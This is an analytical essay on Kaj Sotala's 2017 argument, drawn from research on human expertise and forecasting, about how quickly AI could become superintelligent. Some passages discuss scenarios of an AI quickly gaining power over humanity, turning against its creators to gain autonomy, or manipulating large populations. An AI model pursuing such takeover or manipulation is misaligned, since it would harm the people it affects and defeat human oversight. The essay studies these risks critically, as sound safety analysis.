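# Kaj Sotala's argument from human expertise about rapid superintelligence

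## What makes expertise possible

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (*Physica Scripta*, 2017), Kaj Sotala asks how much more capable than humans AI could become, and how much time and how many resources it would need to acquire superhuman capability. The second question bears on takeoff speed, which is how long AI takes to go from roughly human-level to far superhuman capability.

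Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky think a fast leap to superintelligence is possible, and both have sketched scenarios in which an AI quickly gains power over humanity. Others, including the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, think the world is too unpredictable for increases in intelligence to keep bringing larger gains. The disagreement matters because an AI that could take control before anyone reacted calls for different preparations from one that improves gradually over decades. Sotala grants that prediction has limits, but argues that humans need not be close to them and that nobody can rule out AI gaining significant real-world capabilities in a fairly short time.

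AI researchers at the time had no precise theory of how a mind acquires capabilities, so Sotala drew on psychological research on human experts. Much of what he uses comes from Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who expected to disagree with each other. Klein studied experts at work and mostly admired them, while Kahneman spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgment went wrong.

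### Recognition and its failures

Klein described a firefighting lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire in a one-storey house, with little effect. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and the floor where they had been standing collapsed as soon as they left. The main fire was in a basement that he did not know existed. At first he attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. In a later interview he could explain what had not matched his expectations: the fire should have responded to the water, the room was much too hot for a small kitchen fire, and a fire that hot should have been loud, but it was quiet.

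Sotala retells the case to explain mental representations, the learned structures an expert uses to judge what matters in a situation, what to expect and what to do. The lieutenant had one for ordinary kitchen fires. His intuition was an automatic comparison between that representation and the room, and he felt the mismatch before he could explain it.

Klein's general account of such decisions is the recognition-primed decision model. It grew out of a 1980s study, described in Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), in which most fire commanders thought of only one option, though Klein's team had expected them to compare two. In the model, an expert first recognises a situation as a familiar kind, and so knows which goals are sensible, which cues to watch, what to expect and what the usual response is. The expert then imagines carrying out that response, and acts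 if it would work. If it has a flaw, the expert tries to repair it, and considers the next most plausible option only if the repair fails. Experts can also use this kind of mental simulation to work backwards from what they observe to its cause. Given time, the lieutenant might have worked out that a basement fire explained everything he had noticed.

Experiments on chess players support the idea that experts draw on stored patterns. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe how William Chase and Herbert Simon gave players a brief look at a board and then asked them to recall it. Masters recalled positions from real games better than weaker players did, but they had no advantage with random arrangements of pieces. Their advantage therefore came from knowledge of how chess games go, not from a better memory in general.

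Kahneman's formative experience gave him less reason to trust experts. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. He still felt certain after learning this, and he named this unwarranted confidence the illusion of validity. He went on to build the field of heuristics and biases with Amos Tversky, which studies the mental shortcuts behind such judgments and the systematic errors they cause.

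Experts often perform poorly in this research. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasters, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas did better in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Lewis Goldberg later asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and fitted a statistical model to each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the model was nearly always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. Since each model used only that clinician's own weighting of the test scores, Kahneman and Klein conclude that inconsistency made the humans much less accurate.

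The two fields conflict partly because they judge professionals by different standards. Klein's colleagues compare professionals with their best peers, while Kahneman's compare them with a model that uses the available information as well as possible. An experienced clinician can easily outperform a novice but still do worse than a formula.

### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein agreed in 2009 that an expert's intuition can be only as reliable as the environment and the expert's chance to learn it allow. They call an environment highly valid when there are stable relationships between objectively identifiable cues and later events, or between cues and the results of possible actions. Validity is a property of the domain. For example, there are very probably early signs that a burning building will collapse, whether or not the fire commander can name them.

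Kahneman and Klein class firefighting and medicine as fairly valid environments. Poker and warfare are also valid, despite their uncertainty, because the best moves reliably improve the odds. Predicting the price of an individual stock has close to zero validity, because the price would already reflect any public information that could predict it.

Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts in the same class, but their reasoning here is more open to challenge. They cite Philip Tetlock's finding that highly educated specialists forecast distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers did. From this they infer that the problem is the environment and that the task is "simply impossible". They add that if the embryos that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would have gone very differently, and nobody can say how. This thought experiment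 is persuasive for forecasts spanning decades. But the failure of human forecasters does not by itself show that the task is impossible, and, as Sotala points out, Kahneman and Klein never say how long "long-term" is.

To become skilled, a learner needs prolonged practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal", in addition to a valid environment. Feedback is information about whether a prediction or an action was right, and it can be missing or misleading. Larrick and Feiler observe that a manager finds out how the people she hired turned out but seldom learns about those she turned away. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with misleading feedback "wicked". His example is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing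 his hands in between, so he infected the patients himself and his predictions came true.

Not all the practice has to be first-hand. Kahneman and Klein count as practice the fires that commanders have imagined and discussed with colleagues, along with those they have fought. In Larrick and Feiler's example, medical students learn from thousands of past studies, then refine that knowledge by treating patients. Experts cannot use their own confidence to judge whether an intuition is sound, because a mistaken one feels much the same.

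These conditions apply to skilled *intuition*, and other kinds of competence don't require all of them. Kahneman and Klein cite a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of studies) of 136 comparisons between clinicians and mechanical rules, most of them in psychology and medicine. The rules did better in 63 comparisons and the clinicians in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Kahneman and Klein take this as evidence about low-validity environments, where cues are weak. A statistical analysis is more likely than a person to find such cues, and an algorithm then applies them consistently. The gain is modest, since the algorithms' forecasts were also often wrong. Algorithms also beat people in highly predictable environments, where humans fail mainly through lapses of attention.

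A field without trustworthy expert intuition may therefore still contain something to learn. The cues may be too faint for people to pick up from experience, or the feedback too poor. Every method fails only where validity is zero. In the studies they reviewed, however, Kahneman and Klein know of no clear case in which clinicians missed a strong cue that an algorithm found and used. They also list what building an algorithm requires, including a body of similar cases, a reliable measure of the outcome, and conditions that will not soon change.

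### Forecasters and analysts

In a 1992 review that both Sotala and Kahneman and Klein draw on, James Shanteau sorted professions by how well their experienced members perform. In the version Sotala reproduces, the good performers include weather forecasters, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and livestock judges. The poor performers include clinical psychologists, court judges, parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts.

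Sotala uses two of these jobs to explain the difference. A weather forecaster faces the same task every day and applies the same criteria to it. The outcome is objective and arrives quickly, and formal tools help show why a forecast succeeded or failed. Larrick and Feiler cite research from the 1970s in which it rained on 90% of the occasions when forecasters had given a 90% chance of rain. People in general tend to be right only about 70% of the time when they are 90% confident of a prediction.

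An intelligence analyst may get a different kind of problem each time, with different clues, so it is hard to know which lessons carry over. Many of the questions are partly matters of interpretation, and the analyst often never finds out whether the answer was right. Sotala emphasizes this lack of feedback. Larrick and Feiler treat feedback and the predictability of the task as separate limits, but Shanteau's lists alone are not enough to distinguish them, because a job like the analyst's may well have too little of both. The distinction matters because better records of past judgments would help an analyst who lacked only feedback, but not one whose subject was unpredictable.

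Expertise also varies between tasks within a profession. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists, and Kahneman and Klein think such mixed results are the rule. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may judge a company's commercial prospects well but have no skill at telling whether its shares are underpriced.

### Practice and predictability

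If expertise depends on regularities, practice should improve performance more in predictable activities. Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald tested this in *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (2014), a meta-analysis of 88 studies with 11,135 participants. They defined deliberate practice as structured activity designed to improve performance. It accounted for 24% of the variation in performance between people in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in those with low predictability, such as handling an aviation emergency.

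Sotala cites the result as a sign that practice helps more in predictable domains, and the percentages do rise with predictability. Two things weaken the result as a test of Kahneman and Klein's view. First, Macnamara and colleagues rated predictability by how much a task can change while someone is planning and acting, and by the range of possible actions. This is not quite the same as validity, because an aviation emergency changes fast but the instruments may still give cues that a trained pilot can trust. Second, the percentages describe differences between people, not how much any one person improves. Even if nobody has a skill without training and everybody gains it with training, practice could explain only a small percentage of the differences if all the people in a study had practised for about the same time.

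The three psychologists later published a correction. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) gives the revised overall share as 14%, up from 12%. The share for games fell from 26% to 24%, while music rose from 21% to 23%, sports from 18% to 20%, and education from 4% to 5%. Professions remained lowest, at about 1%. The shares by level of predictability quoted above are the original ones, but a correction of about two percentage points would hardly close the gap between 24% and 4%.

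A larger dispute concerns what should count as deliberate practice. Anders Ericsson, whose work on violinists had introduced the idea in 1993, objected that the meta-analysis had included lectures, team training and ordinary studying. In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, Ericsson and Harwell (2019) kept only the studies that met stricter criteria for practice and for measuring performance, and found that practice explained 29% of the variation. People remember their hours of practice imperfectly, and noisy measures make a correlation look weaker than it is. When Ericsson and Harwell corrected for measurement error, the share rose to 61%.

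The 61% figure depends heavily on how reliable the estimates of practice are assumed to be. The standard method divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. Ericsson and Harwell's correlation was 0.54. With a reliability of 0.6 for practice and 0.8 for performance, it becomes 0.78, which squares to 61%. Hambrick and colleagues point out that Ericsson had earlier reported reliabilities of 0.7 to 0.8 for such estimates of practice. With 0.8 for both measures, practice would account for only about 46% of the differences between people.

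## Sotala's argument step by step

Sotala takes the conditions that Kahneman and Klein set for skilled intuition, a valid environment and good feedback, and asks how tightly they would constrain an AI. He does not number his premises, but they run roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to learn, from few observations, which actions best serve one's goals.
2. Human experts do this with mental representations. An AI cannot try every possibility either, so it too must learn models that exploit regularities in the world.
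3. Low validity and poor feedback therefore limit AI as well as humans.
4. How valid a domain is depends partly on the predictor's mind and tools.
5. Nothing suggests that human biology happens to stop where the limits of useful intelligence lie.
6. In many domains an AI can get feedback from stored records or by playing against itself, without slow interaction with the world.
7. Conclusion: AI could come to outperform humans substantially in many domains, and possibly fast.

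### Intelligence as learned prediction

The definition comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who drew on 70 earlier ones to define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their formal version, an agent acts in discrete steps and receives an observation and a reward after each action. Its intelligence is the reward it can expect across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. An agent that is slow to learn what brings reward therefore gets less of it. This fits Sotala's reading, in which intelligence means learning to predict the best actions from the smallest possible set of observations.

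He then assumes that expertise in any field is this same ability, which lets him apply research on firefighters and chess players. Bostrom distinguishes a speed superintelligence, which thinks faster than humans, a collective one, which consists of many smaller minds, and a quality one, which is vastly smarter. Sotala's assumption narrows the subject, because his definition ​best fits a quality superintelligence. An AI with ordinary judgment that ran a thousand times faster than a person might learn no more from each observation than people do, but could still be very hard to compete with.

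In Klein's account, an expert's representation picks out the fewest cues needed to choose the right action. Sotala thinks machine learning has the same aim. In older systems, programmers decided which features of the data mattered, whereas deep learning systems discover useful features largely by themselves. In deep reinforcement learning, a system learns to estimate how valuable a situation is and then acts to reach valuable ones, much as a diver learns what a good dive feels like and tries to reproduce the feeling. An AI's models could also be larger than human representations and use cues that people miss. Sotala leaves aside models that work better than human representations because he wants to show that roughly human-like ones would be enough for superhuman capability.

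His support for this step is weak. He writes that nobody has presented a serious alternative account of how expertise works, so he assumes that a superintelligence would depend at least partly on models like those of human experts. But psychologists developed that account to explain people. The statistical formulas that outperformed clinicians in Meehl's review had nothing like a clinician's representation of a patient, and an AI might likewise be capable in ways that no human expert is. Sotala's third premise holds despite this objection, because even a formula has to be derived from a record of outcomes that contains some regularity. His estimates of what an AI would gain from changes such as a larger working memory depend much more on the AI resembling humans.

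### Where the limits lie

Sotala points out that validity also depends on who is predicting, whereas Kahneman and Klein treat it as a property of the domain. Weather forecasters once had almost no objective cues and relied mostly on guesswork and intuition, until modern meteorological theory made the domain much more valid. He infers that domains with low validity for people today could become more valid for a more capable mind, and suggests the behaviour of individual people as one possible example.

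The two views are compatible. The atmosphere followed the same regularities before anyone understood them, and the theory helped forecasters recognise cues they had missed. The example shows that a domain can be more predictable than it looks, but not which of the domains that seem unpredictable today are more predictable than they look. Forecasting also improved because of satellites, weather stations and fast computers, which took decades to develop. Better prediction might be possible in a domain in principle and still come slowly.

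Sotala expects the gains from greater intelligence to diminish sharply at some point, but sees no obvious reason for that point to be the human level. Several constraints limit the brain regardless of how useful more intelligence would be, including the size of the birth canal, the energy that brain cells need, the speed of signals in neurons, and the growing share of the brain that wiring takes up as brains get larger.

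This is a good reason to doubt that humans are exactly at the limit, but it gives no estimate of how far away the limit is. Sotala mentions that returns to intelligence may have been diminishing all along, while still being large enough for selection to keep favoring greater intelligence. In that case, a mind well beyond the human level might be possible but gain rather little from its extra intelligence.

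Even with plenty of room for improvement, an AI would progress slowly if it had to learn everything by acting in the world and waiting for results. Sotala argues that a learner can also get feedback from records by predicting what they contain and then checking, as chess students do when they guess a grandmaster's next move. In chess or Go, an AI can play against itself because it can simulate the game perfectly. It can simulate people only as well as it already understands them, so it would need recorded data to learn more about them. Sotala accepts that physics would probably require new experiments, but thinks an AI might become capable enough through the fields it can learn fastest.

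### Simulation and pattern recognition

Sotala divides expertise into two parts to judge what an AI could gain. The first is acquiring representations (models, in an AI's case), which he equates with pattern recognition. The second is using them in simulations. A firefighter who imagines attaching a rescue harness in different places must already know how the harness would pull on the person's body in each place. Likewise, an AI with vast computing power could not simulate much without good models of the things being simulated.

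According to Klein, people's mental simulations tend to involve only about three causal factors and six transitions, perhaps because working memory can't hold more. Computer models can already have tens of thousands of variables, though Sotala expects that flexibly combining diverse models in one simulation would take considerably more memory and computing power. An AI that managed this could consider many more causes at once than a person can.

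An AI's simulations could also be explicit, which would make them easier to correct. Sotala borrows an example from Klein, in which a professor forecast what would happen when Poland moved from socialism to a market economy. The professor considered inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange, and was right in many respects. In the preprint of the paper, Sotala quotes the forecast that unemployment would start rising after about six months, from less than 1% to maybe 10%. It rose more slowly, probably because the government was less ruthless about closing unproductive plants than it had promised. The next version of the professor's model could include the government's caution as a variable. Less sophisticated experts ran no simulation and relied mostly on ideology, so they had no model to correct.

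Sotala thinks this one variable might considerably improve the simulation. It might, but a single anecdote cannot show how much accuracy an extra variable usually adds. Extra variables can even make forecasts worse if there are too few past cases to estimate each variable's weight.

An AI might also follow several lines of thought at once. Someone forecasting whether Saudi Arabia will cut oil production has to research its finances and then world demand, while keeping the overall question in mind. A team can divide the work, but each member must read much of the same material, and they can share what they learn only as fast as they can write and read. Sotala imagines an AI whose main stream of attention stays on the overall question while other streams research its parts and add their findings to a shared memory.

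He illustrates the idea with LIDA, a computer model of the mind in which groups of small programs compete for attention and only the winning group sends its information to the rest of the system. In his variation, every group that passes a threshold gets its own stream, and a supervising stream divides resources among them. He does not claim that a real AI would work this way.

In pattern recognition, an AI's advantage would come from finding regularities that people overlook. One of Sotala's examples is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, largely by recognizing which board patterns lead to victory. Professionals who watched found some of its moves creative and new.

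More hardware alone might not bring these gains. Differences in working memory between people may reflect how well they separate relevant from irrelevant information, which is more a software problem than a shortage of storage. Sotala therefore expects progress to require better algorithms too. An AI might find them by first becoming expert in mathematics, programming and theoretical computer science, where it could learn from worked proofs and a library of problem-solving methods. He also cites Yudkowsky's point that steady gains in intelligence cannot always require exponentially more hardware, because the human brain is only four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

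### Adapting without a master plan

Fictional geniuses often make intricate plans that allow for every contingency. Sotala thinks people are right to find such plans unrealistic. He considers them "surely impossible", even for a superintelligence, because of the limits of prediction.

Sotala expects an AI to act more like an expert playing a game. In most games, an expert cannot calculate a winning strategy from the first move, but still beats a novice by responding better as the game develops. An AI could likewise keep revising its plans and react to new situations faster than its human opponents. Even if it failed to foresee a rare event, it might still predict better than anyone how people would respond to that event. This partly answers the objection that the world is too unpredictable for intelligence to help much, because both sides in a contest face uncertainty and the side that handles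 it better has an advantage.

Games are a favourable comparison, though, because the rules stay fixed, each move gets a prompt reply, and the expert faces a single novice. A general AI would arrive in a world that already had many narrow AI systems, each very good at a limited range of tasks. Sotala acknowledges that some of these could detect and react to a general AI, and that tools for profiling and manipulating people would probably exist by then. He leaves the effects of these systems and tools outside the scope of the paper.

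This is a large omission, because an AI's power over people depends on their tools as well as their minds. Sotala cites Brian Tomasik, who discusses the problem in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014). Tomasik expects AI to overtake humans gradually in many narrow fields before it overtakes them in all fields. For example, an AI skilled at war games could help people plan a military response to a rogue AI. He also mentions the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, when an automatic circuit breaker stopped a spiral too fast for people to follow. But he accepts that the speed of digital minds and the ease of copying them are perhaps the best arguments for a fast takeoff, and that even AI below human level could be very disruptive.

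Sotala took up part of this problem the following year in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018). He considers a world with several general AIs, where one might turn against its creators merely to gain autonomy and fend off takeover attempts by more powerful rivals. He also notes that the danger depends on the world's defences, which determine, for example, how skilled an AI must be at biological warfare to pose a major risk. The danger is still not small, since someone of ordinary human intelligence who controlled a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war.

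### From the preprint to the revised manuscript

Sotala rejected the master plan in both versions of the 2017 paper, but he changed his conclusions about limits and speed. In the preprint, first written in September 2016, he concluded that the limits of prediction hardly restrict AI's capabilities in practice. He also saw no way to set a practical minimum for how long an AI would need to become superhuman, beyond the trivial point that it could not happen instantly. Takeover within "mere days or weeks" therefore still seemed plausible to him.

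In an online comment, Sotala (2017) called the published version "somewhat revised", but neither claim appears in the revised manuscript. There Sotala sees "a reasonable chance" that AI could substantially outperform humans in many domains, and says the speed depends on how soon better algorithms and hardware become available. Progress could be very fast if an AI at roughly human level needed little more than larger simulations and more streams of attention to improve, but would presumably be slower if it needed new ideas. He kept the more modest claim that nobody can rule out rapid development.

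The definition of intelligence is also new in the revision, and Sotala is more careful there about comparing AI with people. In the preprint he saw strong reason to expect AI to have roughly human-like representations, because those of human experts are in a sense optimal solutions. In the revision he notes that the machine-learning models of the time were much more limited than human representations, and he expects future models to differ from them in various respects. He adds that it is unclear how large an AI's advantage in prediction would be. He also dropped a passage about a twenty-fold advantage in learning speed, which compared AlphaGo's training, which took perhaps a year, with Lee Sedol's professional career since 1995.

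The revised conclusion is easier to defend. If nobody can find a lower bound on the time, a takeover within days is possible as far as anyone knows, but its probability could be one in two or one in a million. Narrowing that range would require evidence about how fast algorithms and hardware improve and how much each improvement adds. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* contains a similar objection to Bostrom's argument that all humans fall within a narrow band of possible intelligence. Even if the band is narrow, its width does not show how long AI development will take to cross it. Sotala's point about biology likewise suggests that there is room for intelligence above the human level, but it does not show how quickly an AI would get there.

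In 2017, Sotala left open whether AI needs new ideas. He took a position on a related question in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs for AGI* (2025), arguing that large language models would need breakthroughs even to reach general intelligence. He gave several models a sliding-tile puzzle that can be solved in 15 moves. They made illegal moves, and GPT-4.5 claimed that its 30-move answer was the shortest. But when he began by asking Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it named a suitable algorithm and then wrote a program that found the 15-move solution.

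Sotala took such failures as a sign that the models could not generalise well from what they had learned. Those models are now out of date, but he wrote that later models' success on the same tasks would not change his mind, because companies could train models specifically for those tasks. In any case, his 2017 condition concerns the step from human-level to superhuman ability, so AI could need new ideas to reach the human level and still go beyond it quickly.

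## Are humans near the limits of prediction?

Sotala's conclusion requires that intelligence can exceed the human level, and the critics he answers think the world limits how far it can do so. Sotala quotes Lawrence's description of how quickly uncertainty builds up in forecasts, until the future becomes "too misty to compute any more". More computing power doesn't help beyond that point. Exact simulation gets exponentially more complex the further ahead it runs, so any mind has to use simplified models, whose errors accumulate. Lawrence compares this with machining, where engineers can cut parts ever more precisely but never with infinite precision. Because good decisions depend on forecasts, he concludes that a limit on prediction also limits intelligence.

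Sotala says the AI researcher Monica Anderson made a similar argument in 2010. In his summary of both arguments, extra intelligence brings little benefit past a certain point, because a thinker would need exponentially more resources to evaluate the growing number of possibilities. Neither argument puts that point at the human level. Lawrence tends to agree with Bostrom that intelligence will level off far above ours, though he doubts the results will be unimaginable.

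The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical about forecasting in particular. They expect AI to gain no meaningful superiority in geopolitical forecasting or mass persuasion, because human judgment and understanding of context remain essential there, according to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Austin ML Journal Club's summary of their paper of the same name. This differs from Lawrence's argument because AI might later acquire the human judgment it lacks, whereas a limit in the world would remain. The magazine Prospect reports that they also think AI will probably stay bad at predicting rare and surprising events such as revolutions, which is closer to Lawrence's view. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes several of their claims, including their doubts that superintelligence is possible or even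 a meaningful idea.

### How errors grow

Chaos theory makes the argument more precise. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) imagine a mind with unlimited memory and computing power, bound only by the laws of physics. Any limit on that mind also applies to lesser ones. It would have little advantage over people at tasks so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that even unlimited intelligence achieves little. Heninger and Johnson think many predictions about chaotic systems are tasks of the second kind.

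In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster measures the present state of such a system with a small error e₀. After t days the error is

e(t) = e₀ · exp(λt),

where λ is the rate of growth. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some tolerance E. Setting e(t) equal to E and solving for t gives the prediction horizon, which is how far ahead the forecast remains useful:

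H = (1/λ) · ln(E/e₀).

Better measurement reduces e₀ but doesn't change λ, which is a property of the system. The horizon depends on the logarithm of e₀, so even a huge gain in precision extends it only a little. Suppose errors double every two days, so λ is about 0.35 per day. Measuring a thousand times more precisely then extends the horizon by ln(1000)/0.35, or about 20 days, and another thousandfold gain adds another 20 days. Seeing a year further ahead would require an initial error about 10⁵⁵ times smaller.

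The formula assumes a perfect model and unlimited computation. Sotala says that long-term forecasts are limited by uncertain data, uncertain models and available computing time. A more intelligent forecaster could build better models and use computing time more efficiently, but would still need better data to reduce e₀ much. Even then, some uncertainty would remain. Heninger and Johnson point out that quantum mechanics guarantees uncertainty at the atomic scale, and that chaos can amplify it until it affects things people can see.

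Weather is their main example. They write that large simulations of the atmosphere have become steadily better at forecasting a few days ahead, but that after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the local climate. They note that the improvement looks linear, and guess that this is because computing power has grown exponentially while the problem has become exponentially harder. The formula also gives linear improvement if forecasters reduce their initial error by the same percentage every year, since the horizon then grows by the same number of days every year.

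Weather forecasting therefore provides evidence for both sides. Meteorologists found regularities that earlier forecasters had missed, as Sotala says, but each further day of warning still requires a large gain in precision. The ten-day figure describes how well those simulations performed, so the atmosphere could be predictable further ahead. But if errors grow at anything like the illustrative rate, no intelligence could forecast the weather on a particular day next year.

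Even if a superintelligence couldn't predict whether it will rain on a particular day far in the future, it could still estimate how likely rain is at that time of year. Heninger and Johnson accept that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system when they can't predict its exact course, and that a superintelligence might do this better. They add that the statistics of some chaotic systems also change unpredictably, so even statistical forecasts of those systems are impossible.

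### Steering without long forecasts

Several commenters on Heninger and Johnson's post objected that intelligence is mainly useful for influencing events, which often requires little long-range prediction. People cope with weather partly by finding ways to handle whatever comes. A skilled pinball player keeps the game in states they can control and avoids the more chaotic ones.

The formula supports this objection. An agent that can measure and correct a system every day only has to predict it one day ahead. If errors double every two days, they grow by a factor of about 1.4 between corrections, however long the process lasts. Chaos can also help the agent, because a small push at the right moment has large effects.

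Another commenter replied that this works only while the agent stays in contact with the system, and that opponents who react quickly could cancel its pushes with much less intelligence than the agent has, or make themselves hard to predict by basing their choices on random numbers. The reply matters more for politics and war than for the weather, where there is no opponent. It also suggests that an AI's advantage in a contest would depend on how quickly it could observe and act, and not only on how well it could predict.

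Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, though they acknowledge that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic. This unpredictability would make it harder for a superintelligence to control a person precisely over a long period. But manipulation seldom needs such precision. People manipulate each other without knowing exactly what the other person will do, and someone trying to influence a million people needs to predict only the average response.

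### What superforecasters achieved

Sotala's main evidence that humans are not close to the limits of prediction is the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest run by Tetlock. Participants estimated the probability of events such as Robert Mugabe ceasing to be president of Zimbabwe by the end of September 2011. The most accurate participants, called superforecasters, had no special expertise on most of the questions.

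The project measured accuracy with the Brier score. For each possible outcome, the scorer takes the difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it did not), squares it, and adds up the results. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 2, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5. In 2014, for example, one superforecaster thought it 80% likely that Saudi Arabia would not support cuts in oil production. It did not, so the score was (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08. If it had supported cuts, the score would have been 1.28.

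Sotala takes his figures from Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting* and from a 2014 paper by Barbara Mellers and colleagues. At the end of the first year, superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other participants scored 0.37. A forecaster who is always equally confident, and is right exactly as often as that confidence implies, would average 0.37 with a confidence of about 75% and 0.25 with about 85%.

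By the end of the second year, the superforecasters' score was 0.07, which would correspond to a confidence of about 96%. Sotala describes this as an improvement, but scores also depend on the questions. If only one event in 25 happened, someone who gave every event a 4% chance would score about 0.08 without knowing anything about any particular event. Sotala gives no second-year score for the other participants, so it is unclear from his figures how much of the drop in score came from greater skill. The first-year gap may also be partly luck, because superforecasters are by definition the people who scored best.

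Sotala's strongest evidence is that superforecasters were more accurate about events 300 days away than other participants were about events 100 days away. If political uncertainty doubled every two days, like the errors in the illustration, superforecasters would have needed information about 2¹⁰⁰ times more precise. They didn't have it, so either uncertainty about these questions grows much more slowly, or most of the other participants' errors came from their own judgment. Both explanations suggest that most people forecast political events much less accurately than is possible.

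Superforecasters' success shows that typical people are not at the limit of prediction, but it doesn't show that the best people are far from it. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of these results and still expect AI to do no better than a good human team.

The team results give some reason to expect further gains. Forecasters who shared information in teams did better than individuals with similar training, by 0.05 to 0.10 points in the first year and 0.02 to 0.08 in the second. Sotala suggests that an AI with parallel streams of attention could gain more than a human team does. But teams may also do better because members catch each other's mistakes, and an AI that made few mistakes would benefit less from that.

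Sotala also repeats a claim that superforecasters did better than professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. In a footnote he advises caution, since nobody has published official results for the analysts. The claim comes from a *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius, who wrote that a project participant told him superforecasters did about 30% better than the average analyst. Tetlock believes it, but the intelligence agencies have neither confirmed nor denied it.

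Kahneman and Klein left open how far ahead political forecasting becomes impossible, and another footnote gives a rough answer. People can predict geopolitical events up to about a year away with reasonable accuracy, but their accuracy falls towards chance for events three to five years away. Politics within a year is therefore a more valid environment than Kahneman and Klein's general verdict suggests. The three-to-five-year figure is for human forecasters, so a more capable predictor might predict further ahead. But it would be a mistake to extrapolate from the threefold difference between 100 and 300 days, because in a chaotic system better information adds time to the horizon rather than multiplying it.

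### Where their advantage came from

Sotala wants to know how superforecasters succeeded because he expects AI to do the same things on a larger scale. He describes how one of them, Bill Flack, predicted whether tests on Yasser Arafat's remains would find polonium. Flack first read about the tests until he was satisfied that scientists could still detect polonium after several years. He then listed ways it might have got there. Israel or one of Arafat's Palestinian enemies could have poisoned him, or someone could have contaminated the body later to frame Israel. Each possibility made a positive result more likely. In the preprint, Sotala adds that a positive result from either of two European teams would be enough.

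Sotala thinks that considering even moderately more factors might greatly improve forecasts. His reason is that superforecasters saw about three times as far ahead as others, although some spent only a few hours a day on their many questions and so probably did not consider vastly more factors.

This reasoning is weak, because the superforecasters' advantage may have come from something other than extra factors. For example, the statistical models beat the clinicians they were based on using the same test scores, mainly by being consistent. Superforecasters might likewise have made fewer random errors when they turned what they knew into a probability. If so, most people would still be well below the limit, as Sotala says, but larger simulations might not bring an AI closer to it. An AI that had already removed its random errors could not improve further this way.

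Sotala also cites Tetlock and Gardner's finding that superforecasters made fine distinctions, such as between 3% and 4%, and that their forecasts became less accurate when rounded to the nearest 5%. He suggests that an AI that weighed more possibilities could make even finer distinctions. This would improve Brier scores only slightly. If the right probability is p and a forecaster reports q, the average penalty for the error is 2(p − q)². Rounding the right probability to the nearest 5% changes it by at most 2.5 percentage points, which adds at most 0.00125 to the score. The first-year gap between superforecasters and other participants was 0.12, about a hundred times as large. Fine distinctions may still be a sign of careful thinking.

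Careful thinking does not seem to help with events that nobody has imagined. Nassim Taleb argues that such "black swans" have driven much of history. Tetlock and Gardner accept that there is no evidence superforecasters could foresee something like the attacks of 11 September 2001, but argue that they can predict the consequences, such as whether the United States would threaten military action if the Taliban did not hand over Osama bin Laden. This illustrates the kind of question superforecasters answer well, but they did not make this forecast, because the project did not exist in 2001. Since predicting an event's consequences is different from foreseeing the event, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that AI will seldom foresee revolutions, and that would not refute Sotala's point about responding to them.

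### Predicting individual people

Sotala cites two studies of Facebook "likes" to support his suggestion that individual behaviour could become more predictable. In 2013 Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel used likes to predict private traits such as sexual orientation. No human expert would have thought of some of the cues. For instance, men who liked a page called "Being Confused After Waking Up From Naps" were more likely to be heterosexual. In 2015 Youyou and colleagues reported that personality profiles generated from likes were slightly more accurate than profiles made by people's friends.

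Sotala points out that these programs used fairly little data and "not much intelligence", and thinks a more sophisticated method could probably predict more from the same likes. The results show that friends miss regularities that a simple program can find. But no method can extract more information about a person than the likes contain, and the two studies do not show how much of that information the programs missed.

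They also concern traits that people already have. Personality is fairly stable, but what someone does in a particular week depends on illnesses, chance meetings and other people's choices. A program could accurately describe the personalities of a thousand people without being able to predict which of them would change jobs next year. It might still correctly predict how many would, which is enough for an advertiser or a political campaign.

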